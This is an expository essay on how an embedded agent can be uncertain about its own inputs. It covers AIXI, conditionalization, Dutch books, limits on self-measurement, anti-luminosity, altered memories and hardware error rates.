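# How an embedded agent can be uncertain about its own inputs, and what it should do about it

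## The agent that knows its inputs exactly, and the agent that may not

An embedded agent, such as a person, animal or robot, is a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts on. The standard theories of rational belief and choice mostly describe an agent that is separate from its world, receives observations from it and sends actions back. In these theories, the agent may know very little about the world, but it always knows exactly which observation it has received.

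An embedded agent isn't guaranteed to know its inputs exactly, because its sensors, wires, memory and reasoning are physical processes, and any of them can pass on something other than what it received. Input uncertainty is the agent's uncertainty about what its data were, not about what they imply. What such an agent should believe and how it should act is a question for formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief), decision theory, and agent foundations (AI research on what an ideal agent would be).

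### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates the contrast with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He observes the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function that takes in button presses and outputs pixels. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing. He is uncertain only about which one it is, and he never has to think about himself.

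Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to affect, so her choice of action is one more fact about the world. Demski and Garrabrant list four features of agents like her: they lack well-defined input and output channels; they are smaller than their environment, so they cannot store an accurate detailed model of it; they can reason about and improve themselves; and they are made of parts similar to the environment's. These features are connected. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear which channel is the agent's own.

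Alexei's most important feature here is that he has no input channel. A real player could misjudge the colour of a pixel, but Alexei is an idealisation, and the story gives him no eyes or optic nerves that could go wrong. So although he may be mistaken about the game, he always knows exactly what the screen shows.

### The interaction loop of AIXI

AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent due to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the formal counterpart of Alexei. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as running in cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$. The environment answers with an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. Then the next cycle starts. An observation and its reward together make up a percept $e_k$, and the sequence $a_1e_1 \dots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$ is the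 history before cycle $k$. To choose its action, AIXI first gives a weight $W$ to each possible run of percepts $e_{1:m}$, from the first cycle to the last, under a run of actions $a_{1:m}$:

$$W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It then takes the action with the greatest weighted total of future reward:

$$\arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \Big(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Big)\, W(a_{1:m}, e_{1:m})$$

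Here $q$ is a computer program representing a possible environment. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that runs $q$ on the agent's actions and outputs percepts. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length, so simpler environments count for more. In the alternating sums and maxima, the agent plans ahead to the last cycle $m$, averaging over percepts, which it does not choose, and maximising over its own actions.

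The assumption that the agent knows its inputs exactly is in the condition under the sum that defines $W$. In cycle $k$, the agent enters the percepts up to $k-1$ into the formula as constants, and a program keeps its weight only if it prints exactly this string. Hutter describes AIXI as learning by eliminating programs once they become inconsistent with the history, which it remembers in full and perfectly. The rule includes no probability that the stored string differs from the one the environment sent.

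If a symbol did change in storage, the program for the true environment would no longer match AIXI's record, and AIXI would rely instead on some longer program that describes the same environment with that one symbol altered. It could still predict well afterwards, but it would have attributed its own error to the environment, because its hypotheses describe only the environment. Hutter points out that noisy environments are mixtures of deterministic ones, so these hypotheses already include worlds with faulty cameras, but they don't include faults that occur between the percept and the agent.

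Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it believes that it acts on its environment from outside, and that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, the function from histories to actions. They study a variant, joint AIXI, that explains its own actions by the same rules as its percepts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further with agents whose hypotheses are whole universes, including the agent, and which must predict their own actions. Both kinds of agent are closer to Emmy than AIXI is, but only in how they treat their actions. Joint AIXI still predicts its next percept by conditioning on the exact history so far, and the agents of Meulemans and colleagues also rest on Bayesian sequence prediction. An agent can therefore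 be uncertain about its own actions and still read its inputs without error.

### Conditionalization and what it takes for granted

AIXI's elimination of programs is a special case of a much more general rule. Conditionalization tells an agent that has learned a proposition $E$ to set its new probability for any proposition $A$ to its old probability of $A$ given $E$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E) = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A \wedge E)}{P_{\text{old}}(E)}, \qquad P_{\text{old}}(E) > 0.$$

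*What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?* (Pettigrew, 2019) illustrates the rule with a meteorologist, Condi, who knows that a hurricane has hit one of four towns. She assigns a probability of 60% to Panama City, 20% to Pensacola, 15% to Mobile and 5% to Biloxi. She asks a friend whether it struck in Florida, where the first two towns lie. If the friend says yes, she drops Mobile and Biloxi to zero and scales up the other two in proportion, to 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola.

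The calculation is simple because the story rests on three assumptions. The first, which Pettigrew calls Evidential Partition, is that the propositions Condi might learn form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Here, the hurricane hit either Florida or somewhere else.

He also assumes Certain Evidence, which means that Condi becomes certain of the proposition she learns. Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* calls this "dogmatism of perception". Conditionalizing on $E$ makes $E$ certain, since $P_{\text{old}}(E \mid E) = 1$, and no later conditionalization can lower that probability. Fixing the other probabilities also requires the update to be rigid, meaning that it leaves probabilities conditional on $E$ unchanged. The rule then follows: $P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{new}}(A \mid E) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid E)$, where the first step uses certainty and the second uses rigidity.

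The remaining assumption, which does not appear in the formula, is that the agent responds to the proposition it actually received and to no other. Schwarz, in *Isaacs and Russell on updating without evidence*, spells this out as perfect sensitivity: if $E$ is true, the agent is certain to update on $E$, and if $E$ is false, it is certain not to. If the friend answers "no" and Condi, on a bad line, hears "yes", she may do the arithmetic correctly but update on the wrong proposition.

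Philosophers disagree about how widely such assumptions hold. Pettigrew reports that David Lewis took Certain Evidence and Evidential Partition to hold in every case of learning, and also assumed that the agent always had a prior opinion about each thing it might learn. Richard Jeffrey denied Certain Evidence, and Bas van Fraassen, Miriam Schoenfield and Jonathan Weisberg denied Evidential Partition. Pettigrew thinks that all sides accept the assumptions in some important cases, such as reading a number off digital bathroom scales. That seems right if the assumptions are meant as useful approximations, since a person can misread even a digital display.

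### A heat sensor, a wire and a register

Suppose a robot has a heat sensor that sends a signal down a wire to a register, a small memory cell that holds either "hot" or "cold". The robot's reasoning reads the register. The robot can be ignorant in several ways, which people ordinarily call "uncertain observations" without distinguishing between them.

The sensor may cover only one corner of a building, so the robot cannot tell from the register whether there is a fire in another room. This is partial observability, usually modeled with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which specifies how probable each observation is in each state of the world. In the closely related framework of *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, the state of the environment is also generally hidden from the agent, but the agent's history records its percepts exactly as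 received. The robot is uncertain about the rest of the building, but it knows that the register holds "cold".

The sensor may also be noisy and sometimes signal heat in a cold room. If the robot knows roughly how often this happens, it can conditionalize on the proposition that the register holds "hot" and arrive at a middling probability that the room is hot. It can be unsure about the room while being completely certain of the reading. Conditionalization works however unreliable the sensor is, as long as the robot conditions on the reading and not on the room being hot.

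Input uncertainty concerns the next step, from the register to the robot's reasoning. Suppose that the register holds "cold" but a fault in the circuit that reads it makes the robot reason as if it held "hot". This is a misreading, an error between the input that arrived and the input to which the reasoning responds. The robot now conditionalizes on "the register holds 'hot'", which is false. Knowing the sensor's error rate does not help, because that rate covers only errors between the heat and the register. Schwarz makes the same comparison with a temperature sensor, noting that the agent's new beliefs may not track the sensor's state perfectly, just as the sensor's state does not track the temperature perfectly.

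A POMDP has no separate place for such an error. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes an extended model that has both the usual probabilities of observations given environment states and a function that gives the probabilities of the agent's internal states given its observations. The essay uses this function to represent how an agent interprets raw data, for example by turning a camera image into a memory of some object. The function can also represent misreading, if one observation sometimes produces the internal state that belongs to another. When the essay translates an ordinary POMDP into this form, the internal state becomes a probability distribution and the added function becomes an exact Bayesian update, which again leaves out misreading.

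Whether a broken wire between sensor and register is a source of sensor noise or of misreading depends on the boundary, the point in the causal chain at which a signal counts as received and is no longer doubted. The fault is sensor noise if the boundary is at the register, because the wire comes before it, and a misreading if the boundary is at the sensor's output. The choice of boundary also determines the observation, which is the proposition the agent learns according to the model. In the first case the agent learns "the register holds 'hot'", and in the second it learns "the sensor sent 'hot'". Much of the disagreement about input uncertainty is about whether a theorist can always find a boundary beyond which no fault can occur.

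### Transparent evidence, realizability and Dutch books

An agent's evidence is transparent if having it makes the agent certain that this is the evidence it has. In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow describes an internalist, who holds that an agent's total evidence always includes the fact that it is the agent's total evidence, and an externalist, who denies this. Let $E(w)$ be the agent's evidence in world $w$, represented as the set of worlds that evidence leaves open. The evidence is transparent when $E(w') = E(w)$ for every world $w'$ in $E(w)$.

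If evidence is always true, it is transparent exactly when the possible bodies of evidence form a partition. In a partition, any two worlds in the same cell share their evidence. Conversely, if two transparent bodies of evidence have a world in common, the evidence in that world must equal both of them, so they are the same. When evidence is not transparent, an agent's evidence does not settle what evidence it has, as Isaacs and Russell (2022) put it in *Updating Without Evidence*.

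An agent can still misread its input when the possible inputs form a partition. The two possible contents of the robot's register form a partition, but a faulty circuit can make the robot respond to the wrong one. Isaacs and Russell therefore distinguish between an agent following a rule for changing its beliefs and an agent planning to follow the rule but perhaps failing.

Realizability is the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses to which the agent gives positive probability. In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant explain that without it, a Bayesian reasoner still predicts almost as well as the best of its hypotheses, but its probabilities may never settle. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the data is at most $\log(1/\pi)$ lower than that of a hypothesis with prior weight $\pi$. But suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin,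 that it favours heads or that it favours tails to the same degree. If the coin is fair, the agent's confidence will swing back and forth between them forever. Realizability matters for input uncertainty because an agent that assumes all its readings are correct gives no probability to a world in which it has misread one.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose Condi plans to move to 70% for Panama City on learning "Florida", instead of the 75% that conditionalization requires, and a bookmaker knows this. Before the friend answers, the bookmaker sells her a ticket for 75 cents that pays a dollar if the hurricane hit Panama City and refunds her money if it missed Florida. She also accepts a side bet that wins her 1 cent if the hurricane hit Florida and loses her 4 cents if it didn't. Both bets are fair by her current probabilities.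 If she then learns "Florida", the bookmaker buys the ticket back for 70 cents. She loses 5 cents on the ticket and wins 1 cent on the side bet, for a net loss of 4 cents. If the hurricane missed Florida, she gets her 75 cents back but loses the side bet, so she again loses 4 cents.

Pettigrew states the general result, crediting Bruno de Finetti, that any plan that prescribes a single response to each possible piece of evidence exposes the agent to a sure loss of this kind if it departs from conditionalization, while conditionalization does not. The argument works only if its assumptions hold. If Condi can mishear "elsewhere" as "Florida", she may sell the second ticket for 70 cents when it is already worthless, and come out ahead. The bookmaker is then no longer guaranteed a profit, so this particular proof no longer shows that she ought to conditionalize.

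### The main views

The first dispute is over whether input uncertainty is a real problem for an ideal reasoner. Jeffrey, for example, saw no point between the eye and the brain's later processing at which a signal becomes certain.

Defenders of a fixed boundary keep conditionalization. Their agent conditions on the message that arrived at a chosen point and treats every earlier fault as part of the world. Jeffrey's rule lets experience change the probabilities of a set of mutually exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses without making any of them certain, and the related method of virtual evidence describes such a change by likelihood ratios. Externalists in epistemology hold that an agent can have definite evidence that it cannot identify, and they ask what rule it should adopt given this. Another approach has the agent choose its whole policy before any data arrive, so that it can weigh the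 chance of misreading in advance. The most radical proposals give up the input channel. The agent instead models a physical world that includes itself, and it needs a bridge hypothesis about which events in that world are its own inputs.

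## Arguments that an embedded agent cannot be certain of its data

An embedded agent can assign probability 1 to a claim about its own input, even if the claim is false. A robot does this whenever it conditionalizes on "the register holds 'hot'". So the claim that such an agent "cannot be certain" must mean something else. The strongest reading is that certainty is impossible, in the sense that no agent inside its world has a method guaranteed to identify its inputs correctly. A weaker reading is that certainty is unwarranted, because the agent's evidence leaves open that it is wrong. The weakest is that such agents sometimes make mistakes. A theory of ideal reasoning could perhaps leave out occasional mistakes, as it leaves out slips in arithmetic, but it would have to include a limit that holds for ideal reasoners too.

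### The regress through the senses

Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* presents the regress as a dialogue between Jeffrey and a defender of certain evidence. A person who glimpses a cloth in poor light can't be certain that it is green. The defender might reply that she is at least certain that light of a particular colour reached her eye, but the cells of the retina respond to light imperfectly. Nor can she be certain what signal the retina sent, because the optic nerve is a noisy channel. The visual cortex then processes the nerve's output further before the rest of the brain receives it. Appealing to her memory of having seen the cloth only adds another physical process that can fail.

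Each step has the same form. Let $s$ be the claim that one stage was in a certain state, and let $r$ be the signal that the next stage passes on. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(s \mid r)}{P(\neg s \mid r)} = \frac{P(s)}{P(\neg s)} \times \frac{P(r \mid s)}{P(r \mid \neg s)}.$$

If the agent was not already certain of $s$, it can become certain only if $P(r \mid \neg s) = 0$, which means $r$ never arrives when $s$ is false. Even if the optic nerve garbles only one signal in a million, the person should not be certain of what her retina sent.

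The argument needs two premises. The first is that every link has some chance of error. This is an empirical claim, and it is plausible for nerves and wires. Redundant circuits can make errors very rare, but they do not eliminate them. The second is that the agent learns about each stage only through a later one. This is more doubtful because the chain is finite, and defenders of a fixed boundary reply that some message is always the last. Jeffrey, as the essay portrays him, dismisses this reply as "inner-outer hocus pocus", arguing that no clean line separates an external signal from an observed one.

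The regress therefore shows that the agent can't justify certainty about any stage it knows only through a later, fallible one. Every stage may still have worked perfectly this time, so the regress doesn't show that the agent has made an error.

### The same input in two places

An agent that reads its register without error may still not know which register it has read. Demski and Garrabrant imagine two robots, both named Emmy, that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. They ask whether one Emmy should act as though her decisions control both robots, and answer that it depends on where she draws the boundary around herself. Their question is about actions, but the same difficulty arises for inputs.

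Suppose a company installs identical robots in two buildings. One building is on fire, and in the other somebody has left a heater running beside the robot's sensor. Each robot's register holds "hot", and each robot reads it correctly. If the robots also have the same memories and reason deterministically, they form the same beliefs. If each becomes certain that it is in the burning building, one of them is wrong. Better reasoning would not help, because both robots would still reach the same conclusion.

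Each robot can still be certain that "my register holds 'hot'", which is true in both buildings, but it cannot tell which physical register "my" refers to. This matters for theories that represent an observation as a fact about the world, such as "the register in the first building holds 'hot'", because the robot cannot be certain of such a fact.

If such copies exist, the agent cannot be guaranteed to be right about the location, even with perfect wiring. An agent that gives some probability to having a copy elsewhere is not justified in being certain about the location. The argument does not apply to an agent that can rule out copies. Ruling them out is harder for a program, which can run on two machines at once, than for a person, whose exact duplicate would probably require a very large universe.

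### Limits on self-measurement

A third group of arguments concerns how much a part of a system can record about the whole, however good its channels are. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) remarks that "all observation is self-observation", because a detector registers the outside world only through changes in its own state.

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

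The proof divides the whole system into the observer and everything else. Each state $\Gamma$ of the whole determines a state $R(\Gamma)$ of the observer, called its restriction, which includes everything the observer has recorded. If two different states $\Gamma$ and $\Gamma'$ have the same restriction, the observer's records are the same in both, so it cannot tell them apart. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), such pairs exist in the classical case because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) notes that inferring the state of the whole from the observer's state can be ambiguous. For example, a three-bit observer has 8 possible states, but if it is part of a five-bit machine whose bits can vary freely, it would need to distinguish 32.

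Breuer's theorem rules out complete self-knowledge, but it doesn't rule out certainty about any particular input. Suppose the observer is the robot's reasoning circuit and the whole system is the robot. The theorem implies that at least two different states of the robot leave the circuit in exactly the same state. If those two states differ in what the register holds, the circuit can misread the register. But they might differ only in the temperature of a screw, so the theorem is consistent with a circuit that always matches the register.

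Aerts asks whether an observer can check its own accuracy, which is closer to the question of inputs. He treats an observation as a function of the observed thing's state and the observer's state that returns "yes" or "no". An observer is perfect with respect to a property if its answers about that property are right whatever state the observed thing is in. He also requires that a perfect observer have a reversed state, in which it gives the opposite answers.

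Suppose an observer could perfectly observe whether it is perfect. In the reversed state, it answers "no, I am not observing perfectly". By assumption that answer is correct, but then the observer is observing perfectly and should have answered "yes". The contradiction resembles the liar paradox. Aerts concludes that an observer cannot establish whether its own observation was perfect. It may still observe many properties correctly with high probability. A second observer could check the first, but would face the same question about itself. The argument depends on the requirement that the answers can be reversed.

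Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, reaches related limits from a definition that assumes almost nothing about physics. Let $U$ be the set of possible histories of the universe. An inference device is a pair of functions on $U$. $X(u)$ is how the device is set up in history $u$, including the question put to it. $Y(u)$ is its answer, with $1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for each possible value $\gamma$, there is a set-up $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to the question "is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?":

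$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; Y(u) = \delta_\gamma(\Gamma(u)).$$

Here $\delta_\gamma(\Gamma(u))$ is $1$ if $\Gamma(u) = \gamma$ and $-1$ otherwise. The definition covers observation, prediction, memory and control. It is lenient because it counts a right answer even when the device gives it by accident.

Even so, every device fails to infer at least one quantity, its own answer. No device can correctly answer the question "will you answer no?" In this case $\Gamma$ is $Y$, and the question is whether the answer is $-1$. A correct device would have to answer $1$ exactly when its answer is $-1$. This would require $Y(u) = -Y(u)$, which is impossible because $Y(u)$ is either $1$ or $-1$.

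Wolpert also shows that two devices cannot both infer each other if each can be set up independently of the other. Suppose Bob has to determine whether Alice will answer yes, while Alice has to determine whether Bob will answer no. If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, they differ, so at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, a robot could not have two independent circuits that each check the other infallibly. These limits hold even in a finite universe without quantum effects, regardless of computing power.

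However, the quantity that a device must get wrong involves its own answer. Wolpert's theorems don't prevent a device from inferring the contents of a register that doesn't depend on that answer. As with Breuer's theorem, the agent cannot know everything about itself, but it may be able to know this input.

### Programs that describe themselves

A part of a system can sometimes contain a full description of the whole, which is a natural objection to limits of this kind. For example, programs called quines print their own source code. A typical quine contains a template and instructions to print it twice, once as code and once as quoted data, so it doesn't need an endless series of nested descriptions. Demski and Garrabrant use the same technique to write an agent and its universe as two short programs that refer to each other's code.

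But a quine describes its program's text, which the programmer fixed in advance, and not the current state of the machine that runs it. If a bit in some other register flips, the quine still prints the same text. To distinguish every state of the whole system, the observer would have to be in a different state for each one. This is impossible in the five-bit machine, because the observer has only 8 states and the whole machine has 32. In an infinite system, a part may have as many states as the whole, so counting states is not enough to prove the result. The proof then assumes that the observer is in the same state in two different states of the whole system.

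Wolpert's argument, which does not depend on size, is that nothing guarantees an agent will draw the correct conclusion from its prediction computer's output, even if someone loads the correct value into the computer. An embedded agent could therefore have a perfect blueprint of itself and still not know what its register holds now.

### Margins for error

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that we can have a feeling without being able to know that we have it. He calls a condition luminous if anyone who is in it is in a position to know that they are, and he claims that practically no interesting condition is luminous. If a person's evidence consists of how things feel or look to them, then they can't always know what their evidence is.

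Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out the argument with a woman who wakes up freezing at dawn and warms up so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. By noon she feels hot. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, and consider four claims:

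1. At the first moment, she feels cold.
2. Whenever she feels cold, she knows that she does.
3. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, then she feels cold at the next moment.
4. At the last moment, she does not feel cold.

The first two claims imply that she knows at dawn that she feels cold. The third implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these steps leads to the conclusion that she still feels cold at noon, which contradicts the fourth claim. The first and fourth claims are true in the story, so either luminosity (the second) or the margin for error (the third) must be false. Williamson rejects luminosity.

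The argument for the margin for error is that knowledge must be safe from nearby mistakes. In one of Srinivasan's examples, someone looks out of the window and believes that it is raining. It is, but a prankster has covered the window with a screen showing a film of rain. This true belief isn't knowledge, because the person would still have held it if the rain had just stopped. Likewise, if the woman could easily still believe that she feels cold a millisecond after the feeling ends, her belief just before it ends is too risky to be knowledge.

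In the main reply, *Luminosity Regained*, Berker (2008) objects that the argument works only if a feeling and one's beliefs about it can be completely independent even under ideal reflection, which no defender of luminosity would accept. The woman might stop believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold. She would then not falsely believe that she feels cold just afterward, and she could know that she feels cold right up to the last moment she does.

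Srinivasan answers that safety also depends on what could easily have happened. Even if the belief ended on time, a person with limited powers of discrimination could easily have held it slightly too long. She presents this as an empirical assumption about how human beliefs are disposed to change. She also defends a version of the argument based on degrees of confidence, for those who think that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold are linked by their nature. Vanrie (2020), in *Some Problems with the Anti‐Luminosity‐Argument*, holds that nobody, including Srinivasan, has yet given a successful version.

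Others limit the scope of the argument. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, argues that it may work against the luminosity of knowledge but does not simply carry over to belief. People might then be able to tell what they believe, even if they cannot always tell what they know. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, points out that the argument, if sound, covers mental states but not necessarily mental events and processes, which are among the best candidates for luminosity. The arrival of an input is an event, so the argument may not cover it.

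If Williamson is right, certainty is sometimes unwarranted, especially near the border between two conditions. The woman may still know at dawn that she is freezing. Srinivasan's defence relies on facts about human beings, so it does not establish a limit on every possible agent.

The argument is also weaker for a register with two well-separated voltages than for a gauge with a continuous scale. Williamson's own example uses a continuous scale, an unmarked clock whose hand the observer cannot locate exactly.

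### Altered memories

An agent that identified every input correctly on arrival would still depend on its memory of those inputs. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, study agents like AIXI whose memory is part of the environment. In their model, the environment's output at each step replaces the agent's whole memory. The agent does not suspect this at first, and acts on whatever history it finds. They call a history true if it has one entry for each past step and every new memory only adds to the old one, and counterfeit otherwise.

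An agent can sometimes prove that its recorded history is false. If its policy is deterministic, it can work out which actions it would have taken in response to the recorded observations. If the record lists a different action, the record has been altered.

But Orseau and Ring also prove that this check can fail repeatedly. They describe an environment that lets the agent act for $N$ steps, deletes the last $N/2$ entries from its memory, changes the last remaining observation, and starts over. After each change, the recorded actions are still consistent with the agent's policy, because the agent chose all of them before receiving the observation that the environment changed. With $N = 10$, the agent remembers only about 50 of its first 100 steps, and the environment has altered its memory about ten times, a number that keeps growing with time.

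A reliable watch would reveal entries missing from the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring argue, without full proofs, that the agent still cannot rule out a counterfeit history of the right length. An agent that aims to predict accurately, or a reward-seeking agent such as AIXI, eventually behaves predictably in some environments. The environment can then compute how the agent would have acted under a false history and write a matching record. It could also switch the agent's memory at every step between a past of all-0 observations and a past of all-1 observations. Encryption is not a general solution, because the agent can encrypt its memory only in environments that let it modify that memory.

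Orseau and Ring argue that a knowledge-seeking agent, which acts to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, would be harder to deceive. The environment could not keep predicting the agent's actions, so it could make only finitely many undetected changes to a history of the right length. They acknowledge that they have not ruled out that an environment could create a convincing forgery by systematically transforming the true history, without predicting anything.

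Altered memories also affect what the agent should do. Orseau and Ring prove that a deterministic agent can do far worse than one that acts at random. In their example, the environment gives the agent the same memory at the second and third steps. From the third step on, it gives a reward only for an action different from the one at the second step. A deterministic agent does the same thing each time it has the same memory, so it never gets the reward. An agent that chooses at random between two actions gets the reward about half the time.

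These results show that no check for consistency with the agent's policy can expose every forgery. An agent that gives any probability to environments where a forgery would pass the check is therefore not justified in being certain of its record. But the theorems do not show how common these environments are, or that any actual record is false.

Orseau and Ring then consider an agent that knows its memory may be altered. It does not know how many steps have passed, and it may have the same memory $m$ at several different times. This resembles the problem of the two robots, except that the duplicates are spread over time. For an agent that only predicts, in deterministic environments, they define the probability of $m$ as

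$$\rho^*(m) = \sum_q w_q \, \frac{1}{\Gamma} \sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t = m} \gamma_t.$$

Here $w_q$ is the prior weight of environment $q$, and $U(q)_t$ is the memory that $q$ produces at time $t$. The weights $\gamma_t$ give more importance to earlier times, and $\Gamma$ is now their sum. AIXI keeps only programs that print the recorded history, whereas this formula counts any program that ever leaves the agent with memory $m$, even if none of the events recorded in $m$ took place. (Their companion work on a space-time model also lets the environment change the agent's code.) The agent can now doubt its entire past, but the formula still assumes that the agent reads its present memory correctly.

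## The fixed-boundary view: condition on the message that arrived

Demski calls the defender of certain evidence in his dialogue a "dogmatic probabilist". The regress through the senses forces this character to give up his claims about light and retinas, so he retreats to a position about machines that is harder to attack. A designer may distrust a camera and the cable that runs from it, but at some point bits enter the main system, which has to take them as given. The system can then work out what light probably hit the camera. On this view, the agent reasons about faults that occur before this boundary, and its engineers are responsible for any that occur after it.

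### Updating on the message

A commenter on Demski's essay gave the view a more precise form. Let $A$ be "the register holds 'hot'". The robot can't be sure of $A$, because the circuit that reads the register sometimes fails. It should therefore condition on a different proposition, $A^*$: "my inference process received a message saying $A$". $A^*$ can be true when $A$ is false. Every known fault in the senses, wiring and memory goes into the likelihood of $A^*$, which is its probability under each hypothesis. For a hypothesis $H$, such as "there is a fire",

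$$P(A^* \mid H) = P(A^* \mid A)\,P(A \mid H) + P(A^* \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A \mid H).$$

This assumes that the circuit's error rate depends only on what the register holds.

Suppose the robot assigns a 10% probability to a fire. The register holds "hot" 90% of the time if there is a fire and 10% of the time if there isn't, and the circuit passes on the wrong word 5% of the time. The message "hot" then has a probability of $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$ if there is a fire, and 0.14 if there isn't. Conditioning on $A^*$ raises the probability of a fire to $0.086/(0.086 + 0.126)$, or about 41%. Conditioning on $A$ would have raised it to 50%. The robot is now certain that it received the message, but only 81% confident that the register holds "hot".

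The robot has in effect moved its boundary to the point where input enters its inference process, so a fault in the circuit now counts as ordinary noise.

The method also handles messages that express uncertainty. In the commenter's example, a neighbour telephones to say she is 99% sure a burglar alarm went off. The listener can treat the call as an event and estimate how probable it would be with and without an alarm, allowing for the chance that she is overconfident, so he doesn't have to adopt her 99% as his own.

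The best argument for keeping conditionalization is that any signal that changes the agent's beliefs has to reach the part of the agent that does the updating, and the agent could have assigned a probability to that arrival beforehand. Doubt about what happened to the signal before it arrived then needs no new rule.

### Being told something and its being true

The choice between $A$ and $A^*$ matters even when every message is true. Grünwald and Halpern show this in *Updating Probabilities* with puzzles such as the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. If the contestant conditions on "the car is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 each get a probability of 1/2, and she has no reason to switch.

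But she has also learned that the host chose to open door 3. If the car is behind door 2, he had to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he could have opened door 2 or door 3. Let $q$ be the probability that he opens door 3 in that case. Conditioning on his action gives door 1 a probability of $q/(1+q)$, which is 1/3 if he chooses at random. She should then switch.

Grünwald and Halpern call the set of possible car locations the naive space. Their sophisticated space consists of pairs, each made up of a location and what the host reveals. The two calculations agree for a message $E$ exactly when the agent was equally likely to be told $E$ in every world where $E$ is true:

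$$P(\text{told } E \mid w) = P(\text{told } E \mid w') \quad \text{for all } w, w' \text{ in } E \text{ with positive probability.}$$

Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. In the Monty Hall problem it requires $q = 1$, since the host always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 2. But a host with $q = 1$ opens door 2 only when the car is behind door 3, so if he opened door 2, the contestant would be wrong to give doors 1 and 3 equal probabilities. No host strategy makes the naive calculation right for both doors he might open.

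Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition holds for every probability distribution only if no two possible messages can be true together. When messages can be true together, it can still hold for some distributions. For example, it holds if each sensor's possible readings form a partition and a robot chooses which sensor to read without regard to the state of the building. If heat affects which sensor reports, the condition is no longer guaranteed.

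The theorem assumes that messages are accurate, meaning that an agent is told $E$ only if $E$ is true. A misreading violates that assumption, so conditioning on the content of the robot's message then gives the wrong answer, even though "hot" and "cold" exclude one another. The larger space can still represent a misreading if we add pairs in which the register holds "cold" and the message is "hot". *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) attributes such failures to "conditioning within the wrong sample space" rather than to conditioning itself. That diagnosis supports the fixed-boundary view, provided the agent can construct the right space.

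### Redundancy inside the boundary

The robot's certainty about $A^*$ is safe only if its inference process works. The dogmatic probabilist proposes to protect that process with redundancy, for instance by running each computation on separate hardware and comparing the results.

Suppose three copies of a circuit each give the wrong answer 5% of the time, independently of one another, and the system takes the majority answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies fail or all three do:

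$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725.$$

So three copies reduce the error rate from 5% to 0.725%, and five would reduce it to about 0.12%. More copies help as long as each one is right more than half the time and they fail independently, but the rate never reaches zero. The component that counts the votes can also fail.

Engineers also have methods that use fewer resources. An error-correcting code stores extra bits with the data so a circuit can find and repair a flipped bit. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes similar checksums that catch errors in matrix calculations without repeating them in full.

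### How reliable the last message is

Field measurements give some idea of how often such protection fails. *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on error correction for neural networks, collects memory-error rates from large operators. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites an older study of storage at the physics laboratory CERN. *DROIDCCT* (2026) measures how often cryptographic operations fail on phones.

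| Hardware | Amount of use | Errors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 memory in 100,000 ByteDance servers | 8 months | 0.07 per device per month | *RangeGuard* |
| HBM2 memory in 15,000 Huawei accelerators | 2 years | 35 per device per month | *RangeGuard* |
| HBM3 memory in 16,384 graphics processors (GPUs) training Llama 3 | 54 days | 72 interruptions from uncorrectable errors | *RangeGuard* |
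| CERN storage | 97 petabytes written | 1.2 per billion, permanently corrupted | *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* |
| Encryption on phones | Not a fixed period | 3 per 10 billion operations | *DROIDCCT* |

The memory figures can't be compared strictly because they come from different machines and workloads and count different things. The 72 interruptions amount to about one for every 34 years of running a single GPU. They also stopped the job, and an error that stops the machine delays the work but doesn't give the agent a false message.

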